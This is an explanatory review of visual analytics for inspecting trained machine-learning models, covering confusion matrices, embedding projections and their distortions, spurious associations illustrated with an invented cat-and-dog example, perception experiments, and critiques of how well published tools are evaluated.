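# Visual analytics for inspecting machine-learning models

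## How people inspect a trained model through interactive pictures

In visual analytics, a person reasons with interactive pictures while a computer counts, groups and sorts the underlying data. For a trained machine-learning model, the pictures show the input data, the predictions, and some of how the model represents the inputs as it computes the predictions. The analyst is often the engineer who trained the model. The approach is appealing partly because people sometimes notice patterns that nobody thought to write a test for.

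The field began in counter-terrorism. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center, which gave a panel of researchers nine months to write a research agenda. The resulting book, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path* (edited by Cook and Thomas, 2005), defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". The panel wanted software that would help intelligence analysts, who had more immigration records, travel patterns and telephone calls than they could read, "detect the expected and discover the unexpected". *Visual Analytics* (2010), a book from the European research programme VisMaster, gave a more specific definition that explicitly included automated analysis, combined with interactive visualisations, for very large and complex datasets.

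Many visual analytics systems used machine learning to help the analyst. Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, in *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics*, describe tools in which an algorithm sorts a text collection into topics, typically once, before the person starts work. Other researchers studied the model itself. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, found 136 papers of that kind at the IEEE's visualization conferences between 2010 and 2024, with a marked rise after 2016. They cite an early success by Zeiler and Fergus, who won the 2013 ImageNet image-recognition contest with the help of pictures of their network's inner workings.

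Researchers disagree about whether such tools help people find the faults that matter. In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued that existing tools drew on people's ability to spot interpretable patterns but did not help them inspect systematic errors (repeated failures on inputs of one kind) or reduce the spurious associations behind those errors, such as a learned link between grass and dogs.

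### What is on the screen

Most tools show several fairly ordinary charts side by side. Wu and colleagues found few novel designs, and suspect this is because the models are already hard to understand and an unfamiliar chart would add to the difficulty.

People usually start inspecting a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, with a confusion matrix. In the common layout, each row stands for an actual class, each column for a predicted one, and each cell holds the number of test examples with that combination. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal. In *Neo*, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) surveyed 20 practitioners at Apple. Fourteen used the matrix to evaluate models, and seven also looked in it for patterns in the errors, such as a class that the model predicts too often. They note that as a model improves, examples move from the other cells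 onto the diagonal, where the counts can be orders of magnitude larger, and the remaining confusions get harder to see.

A confusion matrix also discards everything about an example except its true and predicted labels. Tools use embeddings to show which examples resemble each other. An embedding is the list of numbers, often hundreds long, that a model uses to represent an input. Each image or sentence is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and inputs that the model treats alike lie close together. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes an engineer who has an embedding of songs and wants to confirm that the nearest neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go".

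People can't view hundreds of dimensions directly, so the tool computes a projection, a flat map of the points. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions along which the points spread most, which makes it useful for studying the overall shape of the data. Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep near neighbours close together while allowing larger distances to be distorted. No flat map can preserve every distance, so two dots that touch on the screen may lie far apart in the model. The axes usually have no meaning, but Smilkov and colleagues let the user define a meaningful one by entering two search terms. The tool finds the average position of the points that match each term and lays out the data along the line between the two averages.

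*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts many ready-made embedding models, which is convenient for exploring a dataset. But a map made with a general-purpose model shows how that model groups the inputs, and the classifier under inspection may group them quite differently.

Analysts eventually need to look at individual examples, which tools show in a gallery of images or a table of texts. *mage* (2020), a system that adds graphical tools to programming notebooks, lets the analyst click a cell of the confusion matrix to see the examples counted in that cell. Standard programming libraries print the same matrix as a static table of numbers.

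An attribution map is a heat map over a single input, brightest in the regions that some method scores as most influential on the prediction. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to compute one. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation work back through the network's calculation from a chosen output to the input. Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Both kinds of map show which regions matter but not why, so a bright area over a dog's back could reflect colour, texture or outline. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, warn that the common practice of pairing attribution methods with inspection by eye is slow and open to confirmation bias. For example, an analyst who already suspects that a model relies on grass will tend to remember the maps that highlight grass.

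Linked selection lets an analyst use these charts together. When the analyst selects examples in one view, every other view highlights them or hides the rest. Statisticians introduced the idea for scatterplots in the late 1970s and early 1980s, calling it brushing. In Ren and colleagues' demonstration, a user with a map of 196,630 wine reviews selects France, Italy and the United States on a bar chart, and the map immediately narrows to the 140,732 reviews from those countries.

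Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, recommended "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", and tools for inspecting models still follow this order. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded 184 papers from the past decade and found selection in 90.2% of them, details-on-demand in 66.3% and filtering in 58.7%.

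### A session with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. All the figures in this example are invented. The test set has 1,000 images, half of each animal, and the model gets 930 right, an accuracy of 93%. The analyst begins with the overview:

| Invented example | Predicted dog | Predicted cat |
|---|---|---|
| Actual dog | 470 | 30 |
| Actual cat | 40 | 460 |

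The confusion matrix is useful but limited. It shows that the model mislabels 8% of cats as dogs and 6% of dogs as cats, and neither rate looks alarming.

An analyst clicks the confusion matrix cell for the 40 cats that the model classified as dogs. The projection highlights those 40 points, most of them in one patch beside the dogs, and the gallery shows their photographs. Many include lawns. Most cats in the test set might be on lawns, so she opens the 460 correctly classified cats for comparison. Grass appears in 30 of the 40 errors but only 20 of the 460 correct images. She can now form a hypothesis about why the model fails, that it treats grass as a sign of a dog, and check it on further data.

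The dataset came with labels for cat and dog and none for grass. Somebody has to add them, and until the analyst noticed the lawns nobody had a reason to. Once the labels exist, the counting is trivial:

| Invented example | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 450 | 440 | 97.8% |
| Dogs off grass | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Cats off grass | 450 | 440 | 97.8% |
| Cats on grass | 50 | 20 | 40% |

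The confusion matrix combined the 50 cats on grass with the 450 other cats, giving an accuracy of 92% for cats. A different model could get 46 of the 50 cats on grass right and 414 of the other 450, and its matrix would be identical even though it had no problem with grass. Overall accuracy is even less informative, since a rule that ignored the animal and called every photograph with grass in it a dog would score 90% on this test. If the four groups were equally common after release, the model's accuracy would fall from 93% to about 74%.

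The 40% still needs checking, because it comes from only fifty images and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 54%. The same images also suggested the hypothesis, so she should collect new photographs of cats on grass. Even those wouldn't show whether grass is responsible, because pictures taken on lawns also tend to have daylight and a more distant animal. A sharper test is to keep the same cat and replace the lawn with a carpet. If the prediction changes from dog to cat, the background caused the error.

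Analysts can easily skip checking what a picture seems to show. Ren and colleagues illustrate their tool with a fictional analyst who colours her map of wine reviews by country, sees regional clusters, supposes that wines from one region taste alike, and then moves on to prices. Her map came from the text of the reviews, so the clusters could equally mean that reviewers use the same phrases or name the region. Endert and colleagues note that people making sense of incomplete data tend to favour plausible explanations over accurate ones, and that the best-known model of how analysts reason explains little about where their hypotheses come from. But in *What you see is what you can change*, Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017) include validation in their account of the work, in which the analyst observes, interprets and validates the result of each change to the data or the model, and then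 refines.

### Systematic errors and spurious associations

Each row of the second table is a slice, a subset of the data whose members share a feature. A systematic error is repeated failure on such a slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues give a formal condition. A model underperforms on a slice *S* when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] - \epsilon$$

where ℓ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, *S* = 1 marks the examples inside the slice, and ε is a margin that depends on the application. For the models they trained, they set the margin at ten percentage points of accuracy. The invented cats on grass clear it easily, at 40% against 95.8% for the other 950 images.

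A spurious association, called a "spurious correlation" in many papers, is a link that a model has learned between a class and a feature that does not define the class. A systematic error appears in the model's results on particular data, and either can occur without the other.

Removing the 50 cats on grass and the 50 dogs off grass from the test set raises accuracy to 97.8% on the remaining 900 images, but the model still links grass with dogs exactly as before. A test set could plausibly lack such images, because a test set from the same source as the training set tends to have the same gaps. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a medical case in which models trained to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors typically use to treat the condition. The models were frequently wrong about patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis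 could be fatal. Overall accuracy can be high despite such errors.

Conversely, a slice can fail without a spurious association. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and identified three common kinds of failing slice: those whose examples are rare in the training data, those where a feature correlates with the class, and those where many labels are wrong. Suppose the 30 misclassified "cats" on grass are really small dogs that an annotator labelled as cats. Both tables would stay the same, but the model would have been right all 30 times and the labels wrong. The analyst could only discover this by looking at the photographs.

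Rarity and correlation often occur together. To test methods for finding slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues built some datasets in which a rare slice made up 1% to 10% of its class, and others in which the class correlated with another feature at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8. In the invented test set, cats on grass are 10% of cats, and the correlation between grass and dogs is 0.8. If the training data had the same proportions, the example would be at the top of both ranges, and it would be hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the failure.

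Ahn and colleagues make a related distinction between missing and misleading associations, also using cats and dogs. An association is missing when a pattern could occur in a class but the model never learned to link the two. For example, a model trained on photographs that include no black cats may classify black cats as dogs. An association is misleading when a pattern occurs disproportionately in another class, as grass does with dogs, so the model may classify a cat on grass as a dog.

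Adding photographs of black cats to the training set should help the model recognize them. To weaken the link between grass and dogs, the mix of photographs matters more than the number. The training set needs cats on lawns and dogs indoors, and more dogs on lawns would only strengthen the link. The two kinds of association also look different on the screen. An attribution map can mark grass, and a gallery can show it recurring from one photograph to the next. A missing pattern leaves less to see, because the attribution map for a black cat that the model calls a dog may simply cover the cat, and the analyst has to notice that the training images contain no others like it.

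## Experiments on what people see in charts and projections

The analyst in the invented session had to notice a pattern and then judge it correctly. Researchers have tested both steps, but mostly with recruited volunteers reading ordinary charts and seldom with engineers inspecting their own models.

The best-known argument for plotting data comes from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who published four small datasets in 1973. *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, by Heer and Bostock, reproduces them in full. Each has eleven pairs of numbers. In all four, x averages 9.0 and y averages 7.5, the standard deviations match, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x with an R² of 0.67. The differences are obvious in scatterplots. The first dataset is a loose cloud around the line, the second is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and in the fourth every point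 but one has the same x value. The summary statistics don't show these differences, just as the overall accuracy of 93% didn't show the problem with cats on grass.

### How accurately people read charts

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, wanted to know which visual properties people decode most accurately. They were statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and they thought chart design was largely unscientific. They listed ten properties and ranked them in advance, drawing on earlier psychophysics and their own trials:

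1. position along a common scale
2. position along scales that are not aligned
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They then tested parts of the ranking on volunteers. In one experiment, people looked at two marked parts of a bar chart and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts they could compare the positions of two marks against one scale. In others the marked parts sat at different heights inside stacked bars, so people had to compare lengths. A second experiment compared bar charts with pie charts, which mostly require judging angles. People made smaller errors when judging position in both experiments. *An experiment in graphical perception* later found that two kinds of position judgment were the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area.

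Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the 1984 study with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and got the same ordering on average. Davis, Pu and colleagues also replicated the comparison, using a statistical model that estimates each person's performance separately, and found that the ranking differs from person to person.

By this ranking, a confusion matrix that shows its counts only as shades of blue relies on one of the properties people read least accurately, though printing the numbers in the cells easily fixes this. A scatterplot relies on position, which people read most accurately. But the volunteers were estimating ratios, while an analyst is usually looking for something she didn't expect. Cleveland and McGill assumed that charts people read more accurately would also make patterns easier to see. They supported this with redrawn charts but did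 not test it on the volunteers.

*Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumption. The study tested 105 people on several tasks, using very simple marks without axes or gridlines. Position on a line again gave the most accurate estimates, slightly ahead of length. Tilt did about as well as position, although the 1984 ranking puts direction and angle two ranks lower. The order changed when people had a tenth of a second to spot the odd one out. They detected differences in area most often, although area was poor for estimating quantities, and length was only moderately good. Lee and colleagues caution that other cues in the displays may have helped with area. Still, scanning a gallery or a map for something odd seems closer to this task than to reading a bar chart, so the classic ranking is a weak guide to what analysts will notice.

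### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

However accurately people judge the distance between two dots, the projection may have distorted it. The steps of t-SNE show how.

The algorithm starts from the embeddings. For each point *i*, it converts the distance to every other point *j* into a similarity:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

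The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user chooses a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until its point has about that many. It then averages the two directions to get a single similarity *p*ᵢⱼ for each pair. Next it places all the points on a plane and gives each pair a second similarity, *q*ᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the distance on the map. Finally it moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

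$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Cluster size is unreliable because the width σᵢ is adjustable. It is small in a tight cluster and large in a loose one, so points in both have about the same number of neighbours at about the same similarity. The map therefore tends to draw both clusters at similar sizes, and the analyst can't tell which group of images the model treats as more varied.

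Distances between clusters are unreliable because similarity falls so quickly with distance. Before normalising, a point six widths away has a similarity of about 0.000000015, and a point twelve widths away has a far smaller one. Both are effectively zero, so the mismatch barely depends on whether the map keeps the second point twice as far away as the first.

Gaps can be artefacts too. Without normalisation, a point one width away has a similarity of 0.61, and a point three widths away has a similarity of 0.011. Similarity falls much more slowly with distance on the map, where those two values correspond to distances of 0.8 and 9.4. A ratio of 3 in the data therefore becomes almost 12 on the screen. The slower fall is meant to stop points from crowding together in two dimensions, but it also widens modest gaps.

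UMAP produces maps similar to t-SNE's by a different method. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, weights the links relative to how far away those neighbours are, and arranges the map so that linked points sit close together and unlinked points sit apart. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to data that have only two dimensions, so the reader can compare each map with the original. Both methods separate the clusters well but get the densities and distances wrong.

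Earlier theorems established that if data form well-separated clusters, the t-SNE map will show them. Analysts need the converse, since they see the map and want to know about the data. In *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) proved that the converse is false, because unclustered data can produce a clustered map. They also showed that clustered data can produce a map without clusters.

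The picture also changes from run to run because both algorithms involve some randomness. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who use these maps to sort cells into types, warns that on a UMAP plot, the orientation of the groups and the distances between them are meaningless.

The maps are still useful for some tasks. A user study that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, and compared distances more accurately with methods such as PCA. In the invented session, most of the 40 misclassified cats sat in one patch beside the dogs. If the map came from t-SNE, it gives the analyst fairly good evidence that those cats are close to one another in the original embedding, but very little evidence that they are close to the dogs. She should measure their distance from the dogs in the embedding itself.

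Projections sometimes separate even close neighbours. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined directions inside a language model, Gemma 2 2B, that respond to particular subjects. Two directions that both concerned music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP did not preserve their closeness.

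### How researchers use these maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They compared the tasks each paper used projections for with the tasks that earlier benchmarks and user studies suggest the method can support. t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which preserves all the pairwise distances as closely as possible, are better for comparing distances, densities, or how well classes separate.

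Papers that looked for clusters, outliers or neighbours mostly chose suitable methods, but papers with other aims chose them far less often. Class separation is the main concern for people who inspect classifiers, because they commonly use projections to show how well a model tells its classes apart. t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the distance between classes, so their projections can make a classifier appear to separate classes more clearly than it does.

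More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern persisted among papers published after two widely read guides, from 2016 and 2019, had explained the pitfalls. Interviews with 12 researchers who use projections suggest why. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, usually one with well-separated groups. Four of the twelve had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they expected reviewers to question anything else. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification."

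"Misuse" in this review means a mismatch between task and method. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable. Jeon and colleagues judged papers by method alone because almost none reported their settings, and they didn't establish how many papers reached a wrong conclusion. The review is good evidence that researchers in this field choose projections carelessly, but weaker evidence about how often this affects their conclusions.

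The heavy use of t-SNE and UMAP may be partly a habit of visual analytics. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections such as PCA much more often. Cashman and colleagues too saw people reading projections in ways that could lead to spurious interpretations.

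### Finding patterns in noise

Accurate charts can also mislead a person who looks at enough of them. If chance alone makes a comparison look interesting 5% of the time, someone who makes 20 independent comparisons on pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks interesting. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

The same applies to browsing a model's errors. Suppose the analyst notices collars in 8 of the 40 misclassified cats (20%) and in 46 of the 460 correctly classified ones (10%). Even if collars had nothing to do with the errors, they would appear in 8 or more of the misclassified cats about one time in twenty. If she has considered twenty features, including bowls, windows, sofas and shadows, she should expect about one such difference by chance. The difference in grass between the errors and the correct images, however, was too large to attribute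 to chance, even after any reasonable number of comparisons.

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people are misled by such patterns. They generated artificial data about shopping and sleep, so they knew which relationships were real. The sleep data, for example, had ten attributes, which make 45 possible pairs, and the researchers built correlations into five of those pairs. Twenty-eight moderately experienced analysts explored the data with an interactive tool and reported anything they thought reliable, according to Hullman and Gelman (2021) in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*. The researchers used eye tracking and questioning to record the comparisons that the analysts made but didn't report.

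Over 60% of the reported insights were false. Garg and Wang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of lecture slides on the experiment, give more of the numbers. Each person reported about 5.5 insights and made about 22 other comparisons without reporting anything. Most of the mistakes were claims that something was there when it wasn't. The slides also compare three ways of checking the claims:

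| Check on the reported insights | Share of surviving claims that were false |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statistical test on the same data | 11% |
| Test on newly generated data | 4.6% |
| Test on the same data, corrected for every comparison made | 6% |

The first row suggests that multiple comparisons were only part of the problem. An ordinary test that didn't adjust for how many comparisons a person had made removed most of the false claims, which means that people were reporting differences too small for their sample to support. The number of comparisons explains the smaller drop from 11% to about 5%. The correction in the last row needs no new data, but it does need a record of the comparisons that led nowhere, and few analysts use an eye tracker that could help provide one.

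The 60% figure shouldn't be applied directly to model inspection, because it depends on how many real patterns the data contain. In the sleep data, 40 of the 45 possible correlations were absent by design. A classifier with several serious faults would have more real problems to find. The scoring also counted trivial and serious mistakes equally. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) contrast the figure with roughly 20% in another study. In their own experiment, participants made many comparisons and earned more for good decisions. Some ways of displaying uncertainty reduced false discoveries, but participants still did worse than a standard statistical correction.

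A chart's design can reduce or worsen the problem. Hullman and Gelman describe two experiments in which novices saw either averages alone or a display that included the individual records. Those who saw only the individual records were less than one-fifth as likely to claim an effect without mentioning its size, and their conclusions depended more on whether there were 50 or 1,000 records. Hullman and Gelman argue that software designers have put too much effort into making patterns easy to see and too little into helping people judge whether the patterns are reliable. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports a benefit from having people show their expectations graphically.

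Software could also count the comparisons a user makes. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, Zhao and colleagues (2016) propose treating every chart as a hypothesis test unless the user says otherwise. If a user filters the data, the system treats the filter as a test of whether the filtered group differs from the whole, and includes that test in its correction for multiple testing. The rule is crude, since people often filter for other reasons, but it doesn't require users to remember what they looked at.

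### Hiding the real plot among random ones

Buja, Wickham and colleagues developed a way to use human viewers to test visual impressions. In a "lineup", named after the police procedure, the researcher hides the real plot among plots of data in which the pattern can't exist, and asks someone who hasn't seen the real one to pick the plot that looks most different. With 20 plots in total, a viewer who is only guessing picks the real one 5% of the time, so a correct choice corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. More viewers make the test stricter. If five people guess independently, the chance that three or more choose correctly is about 0.1%.

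The decoys must keep everything about the data except the pattern being tested. Slides from a course run by CUSO (2015), a group of Swiss universities, show how to make them by shuffling labels. To test whether boys and girls differ in mathematics scores, for example, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels "boy" and "girl" within each country, recalculates the differences and redraws the plot.

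Another example in the slides is a projection of data on gene activity in the brains of 48 paper wasps from four groups, such as queens and workers. The plot is based on 40 randomly selected measurements and shows the groups apart, and the slide includes the question "Is the separation real?" The method behind the plot searches for the directions that best separate the labelled groups. With almost as many measurements as wasps, it can find directions that separate even groups with random labels. Viewers can't tell this from the real plot alone, but they can find out in a few seconds if they see it among 19 versions with shuffled labels.

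An analyst could test a map of a model's errors the same way, by keeping the dots in place, shuffling which ones are coloured as errors, and asking a colleague to find the real map among 19 shuffled ones. A correct choice would be evidence that the errors gather in some part of the map. It wouldn't show that the clusters on the map exist in the embedding, because any distortion from t-SNE would appear in all 20 plots. To test the clusters, she would have to generate data without clusters and run t-SNE again for each decoy.

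### Whether understanding the method helps

If people misread projections because they don't understand them, teaching might help. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between how well people understand projections and how accurately they read them. They recruited 47 university students and excluded three who had been unusually fast or slow, leaving 44. The students answered multiple-choice questions about scatterplots of the UCI Wine data, a standard dataset of chemical measurements on wines.

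Five questions tested whether the students could read a scatterplot. Another fifteen covered PCA and fifteen covered t-SNE. In each set, five questions tested knowledge of the method and ten asked for a conclusion from a plot. One t-SNE question marked two wines and asked whether the distance between them was above average, average, below average or impossible to determine. Students who knew not to trust long distances on a t-SNE map would choose "impossible to determine".

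| Questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reading a scatterplot | 97% |
| Knowledge of PCA | 68% |
| Conclusions from PCA plots | 58% |
| Knowledge of t-SNE | 71% |
| Conclusions from t-SNE plots | 57% |

The students could read scatterplots almost perfectly but still got more than 40% of the conclusions wrong, on questions where guessing would get 25% right. Those who knew more about a method tended to draw better conclusions from its plots, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.80) and 0.45 for t-SNE (0.18 to 0.66).

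These correlations don't show that knowledge caused the better conclusions. Xia and colleagues did not assign anyone to learn the methods, so abler or more careful students may have done well on both sets of questions. The timings fit that explanation, since students who spent longer on the PCA plots also drew more accurate conclusions from them. Some students had been told the topics in advance. Adjusting for this barely changed the correlations, but it can't account for how much anyone studied, which nobody recorded. The knowledge questions always came first and may have reminded students of what they needed for the plots. They were also a rough measure of knowledge, particularly for PCA, where the five answers were only weakly consistent.

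Based on their interviews, Jeon and colleagues also blame poor understanding, yet the published guides seem to have changed little. A more direct test would teach the methods to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then show everyone the same plots.

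## Surveys of published tools: what they support and what they leave out

An analyst who reads a chart correctly still has to change the model or its data. Xing and colleagues looked at how often published tools lead to such changes. They searched papers from 2016 to 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main conference on visualization. They found 198 papers in sessions on machine learning and picked 57 more from other sessions by title. They read all 255 and kept the 184 that described an interactive tool for working on a machine-learning model, dropping papers that used machine learning only to study another subject, as well as surveys and experiments without a concrete tool.

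Six of the researchers coded the papers in 24 categories, covering the model, the charts, the interactions and the actions that people took. After practising on ten papers, pairs of coders worked independently on 41 and agreed 94.21% of the time. One coder handled each of the remaining papers, and a second checked the doubtful cases and a random sample. The high agreement rate is an average that includes categories with little room for dispute, such as whether the model takes images or text. The team also merged and split some categories after the first round and recoded the affected papers, so the rate partly describes an earlier version of the categories.

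### What the tools support

Classification is the most common task, in 43.5% of the papers, followed by language processing (21.7%) and clustering (17.4%). About a quarter of the papers deal with convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Another 19.6% deal with large language models and related networks, mostly since 2022.

Most tools come into play after training. In 118 papers, the tool serves only people who are building a model, not people who are using a finished one. Of these, 95 show the results of evaluating the model, 33 show the preparation of the data, 27 show training in progress, and 25 show how the engineer set up the training. (Xing and colleagues describe the 118 papers as 80% of their sample, but 118 of 184 is 64%. The 80% fits only if it includes the 29 papers that cover both building and using a model.)

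Xing and colleagues think this emphasis favours the symptoms of failure over the causes, which often lie in the data. In the invented example, evaluation showed that the model failed on cats on grass, but fixing it took a different mix of training photographs. The most common change in the 118 papers was to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that an engineer chooses before training. Such changes appear in 39 papers, and edits to the data appear in 20. In the example, a new learning rate would probably have helped little, because the model had seen hardly any cats on grass.

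The survey also sorts all 184 papers by what people did with what they had seen:

| Action reported in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete action inside the tool | 111 | 60.3% |
| Concrete action outside the tool, for example in code | 23 | 12.5% |
| Envisioned action only | 22 | 12.0% |
| No action | 28 | 15.2% |

The share in the first row has grown to roughly 65% in the papers from 2022 onwards. Part of the growth comes from tools for language models, where the action is often to reword a prompt. That can improve an answer, but it doesn't change the model. Xing and colleagues found that most of these tools offer a text box and a display of the output, with almost nothing to show why one prompt worked and another didn't.

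### Whether the tools help

Xing and colleagues conclude that their work provides "unequivocal evidence showing the merits of using VA in ML workflows", where VA means visual analytics. They rely partly on the counts above and partly on an information-theoretic argument. A developer searching an enormous space of possible models has to decide what to change next. A single statistic such as accuracy discards too much information to guide that decision, and reading the raw data takes too long. A visualization keeps more information than the statistic and takes far less time to read than the data, so the developer can use what she knows to narrow the search.

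The theory is plausible, but it only explains why pictures could help. The counts aren't evidence that they did, because none of the 24 categories records whether the model improved. Suppose the analyst had responded to the grass problem by adding more photographs of dogs on lawns. Her case would still belong in the first row of the table, because she would have taken a concrete action inside the tool, even though it strengthened the link between grass and dogs.

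The papers are also a favourable sample, because the people who built a tool usually wrote the paper about it and have little reason to publish a session where it didn't help. The survey is good evidence that researchers have built many tools that let people change a model. It doesn't show how often those changes improved the model, or whether the same engineers would have done as well with a notebook and a list of errors.

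Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet*, looked for evidence of improvement. They started with 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022 in several visualization journals and conferences. Of these, 76 met their criteria, which included a clear account of how the tool could change a model or its data. They sampled 52 of the 76 and spent two to three hours on each.

In 27 of the 52 papers, someone made at least one change. An expert user did so in 15 of them, and only the authors did in the other 12, in demonstrations they had designed. Nineteen papers described or measured the effect of a change, usually on accuracy or error. The other 33, more than 60%, gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected the model's performance or any other part of the work.

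Xing and colleagues report concrete actions, including those taken outside the tool, in 73% of the papers they surveyed, compared with 52% here. The field may have improved, but the two samples cover different years and venues, and the later one includes many tools for writing prompts. The later survey also doesn't separate actions by independent users from actions by a tool's own authors.

All 52 papers relied on case studies, which describe how someone used the tool and what that person concluded. Two-thirds added users' opinions, and only eight measured how well users performed. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that a few successful cases prove a tool can be useful. To show that it helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with what experts do without it.

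The cases were often easy. Many papers used datasets that machine-learning researchers know thoroughly, such as ImageNet (nine papers) and the MNIST handwritten digits (six). Authors often validated a tool by showing that it revealed a pattern someone had already discovered, but an analyst with a new dataset has no known pattern to look for. Several teams had the same experts help design the tool and then judge it, and in three papers the experts included the authors.

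Readers also can't tell how hard a team had to search for a good example. Subramonyam and Hullman found one paper whose authors said they had explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present. The multiple comparisons problem applies here too, with whole demonstrations in place of charts. If a team tries twenty sessions and publishes the best two, the tool will look more reliable than it is.

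Few authors acknowledged that an explanation found in one dataset needs checking on another. In one exception, a tool summarised a trained model as a set of rules, and some of its expert users objected that the rules might fit only the data at hand. They suggested collecting new data as a safeguard.

Sperrle et al. (2021) observed in *Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* that researchers had been running more evaluations with people, particularly since 2017, but that the studies followed no common structure, which made their results hard to compare.

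Subramonyam and Hullman also defend the field. Much of this work resembles a design study, in which researchers build a tool for one group's problem, try it with a few experts and report what they learned. Such a study can be useful without generalising, and Subramonyam and Hullman accept that it may be too early to expect replicable results. They object when researchers go on to draw general conclusions about the value of human knowledge or of a particular design. They ask researchers to report the model's performance before and after a change, how long users needed to learn the tool, where users got confused, and how much effort went into finding the examples. They call these proposals tentative, since nobody has tested whether they would improve the research.

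Subramonyam and Hullman did not try to cover the whole field in their critique. After a shared trial on five papers, they divided the sample between them, so most papers had only one coder. But their central finding, that most papers did not measure an effect, required less interpretation than judging what kind of knowledge a tool assumes.

The 2026 survey doesn't cite the critique or answer it. It comes closest when Xing and colleagues ask, as a question for future research, how to tell whether a tool that only explains a model improves the results when any changes happen elsewhere, perhaps days later. That open question is hard to reconcile with "unequivocal evidence", at least for the 28 papers that report no action.

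### Whether earlier tools dealt with systematic errors

Neither survey counts the tools that help people find systematic errors or spurious associations. The coding scheme of Xing and colleagues includes "Error/Failure" and "Bias/Fairness/Confusion" among the patterns a user might discover, but both codes are too broad to separate these tools from others. A tool for finding cats on grass could share a code with one that shows which handwritten digits a model mixes up, or one that compares error rates for men and women.

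Testing the claim that existing tools neither help people inspect such errors nor reduce such associations therefore means looking at individual tools. Ahn and colleagues cited four works: ACE, DASH, ConceptExplainer and ConceptExtract. All four help people identify the visual features, such as grass or stripes, that an image classifier relies on. (The reference for ConceptExplainer actually leads to ConceptExplorer, a tool for spotting changes in time-series data. Since Ahn and colleagues describe ConceptExplainer in their text, this is probably a slip.)

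The claim seems fair for two of the four, ACE and ConceptExplainer, at least as Ahn and colleagues describe them. ACE is an algorithm rather than an interactive system. It groups pieces of images into candidate concepts, which are features a person could name. ConceptExplainer lets non-experts explore these kinds of concepts and see which classes share them. A user might learn from either one that a model associates grass with dogs, but they are not designed around the model's errors.

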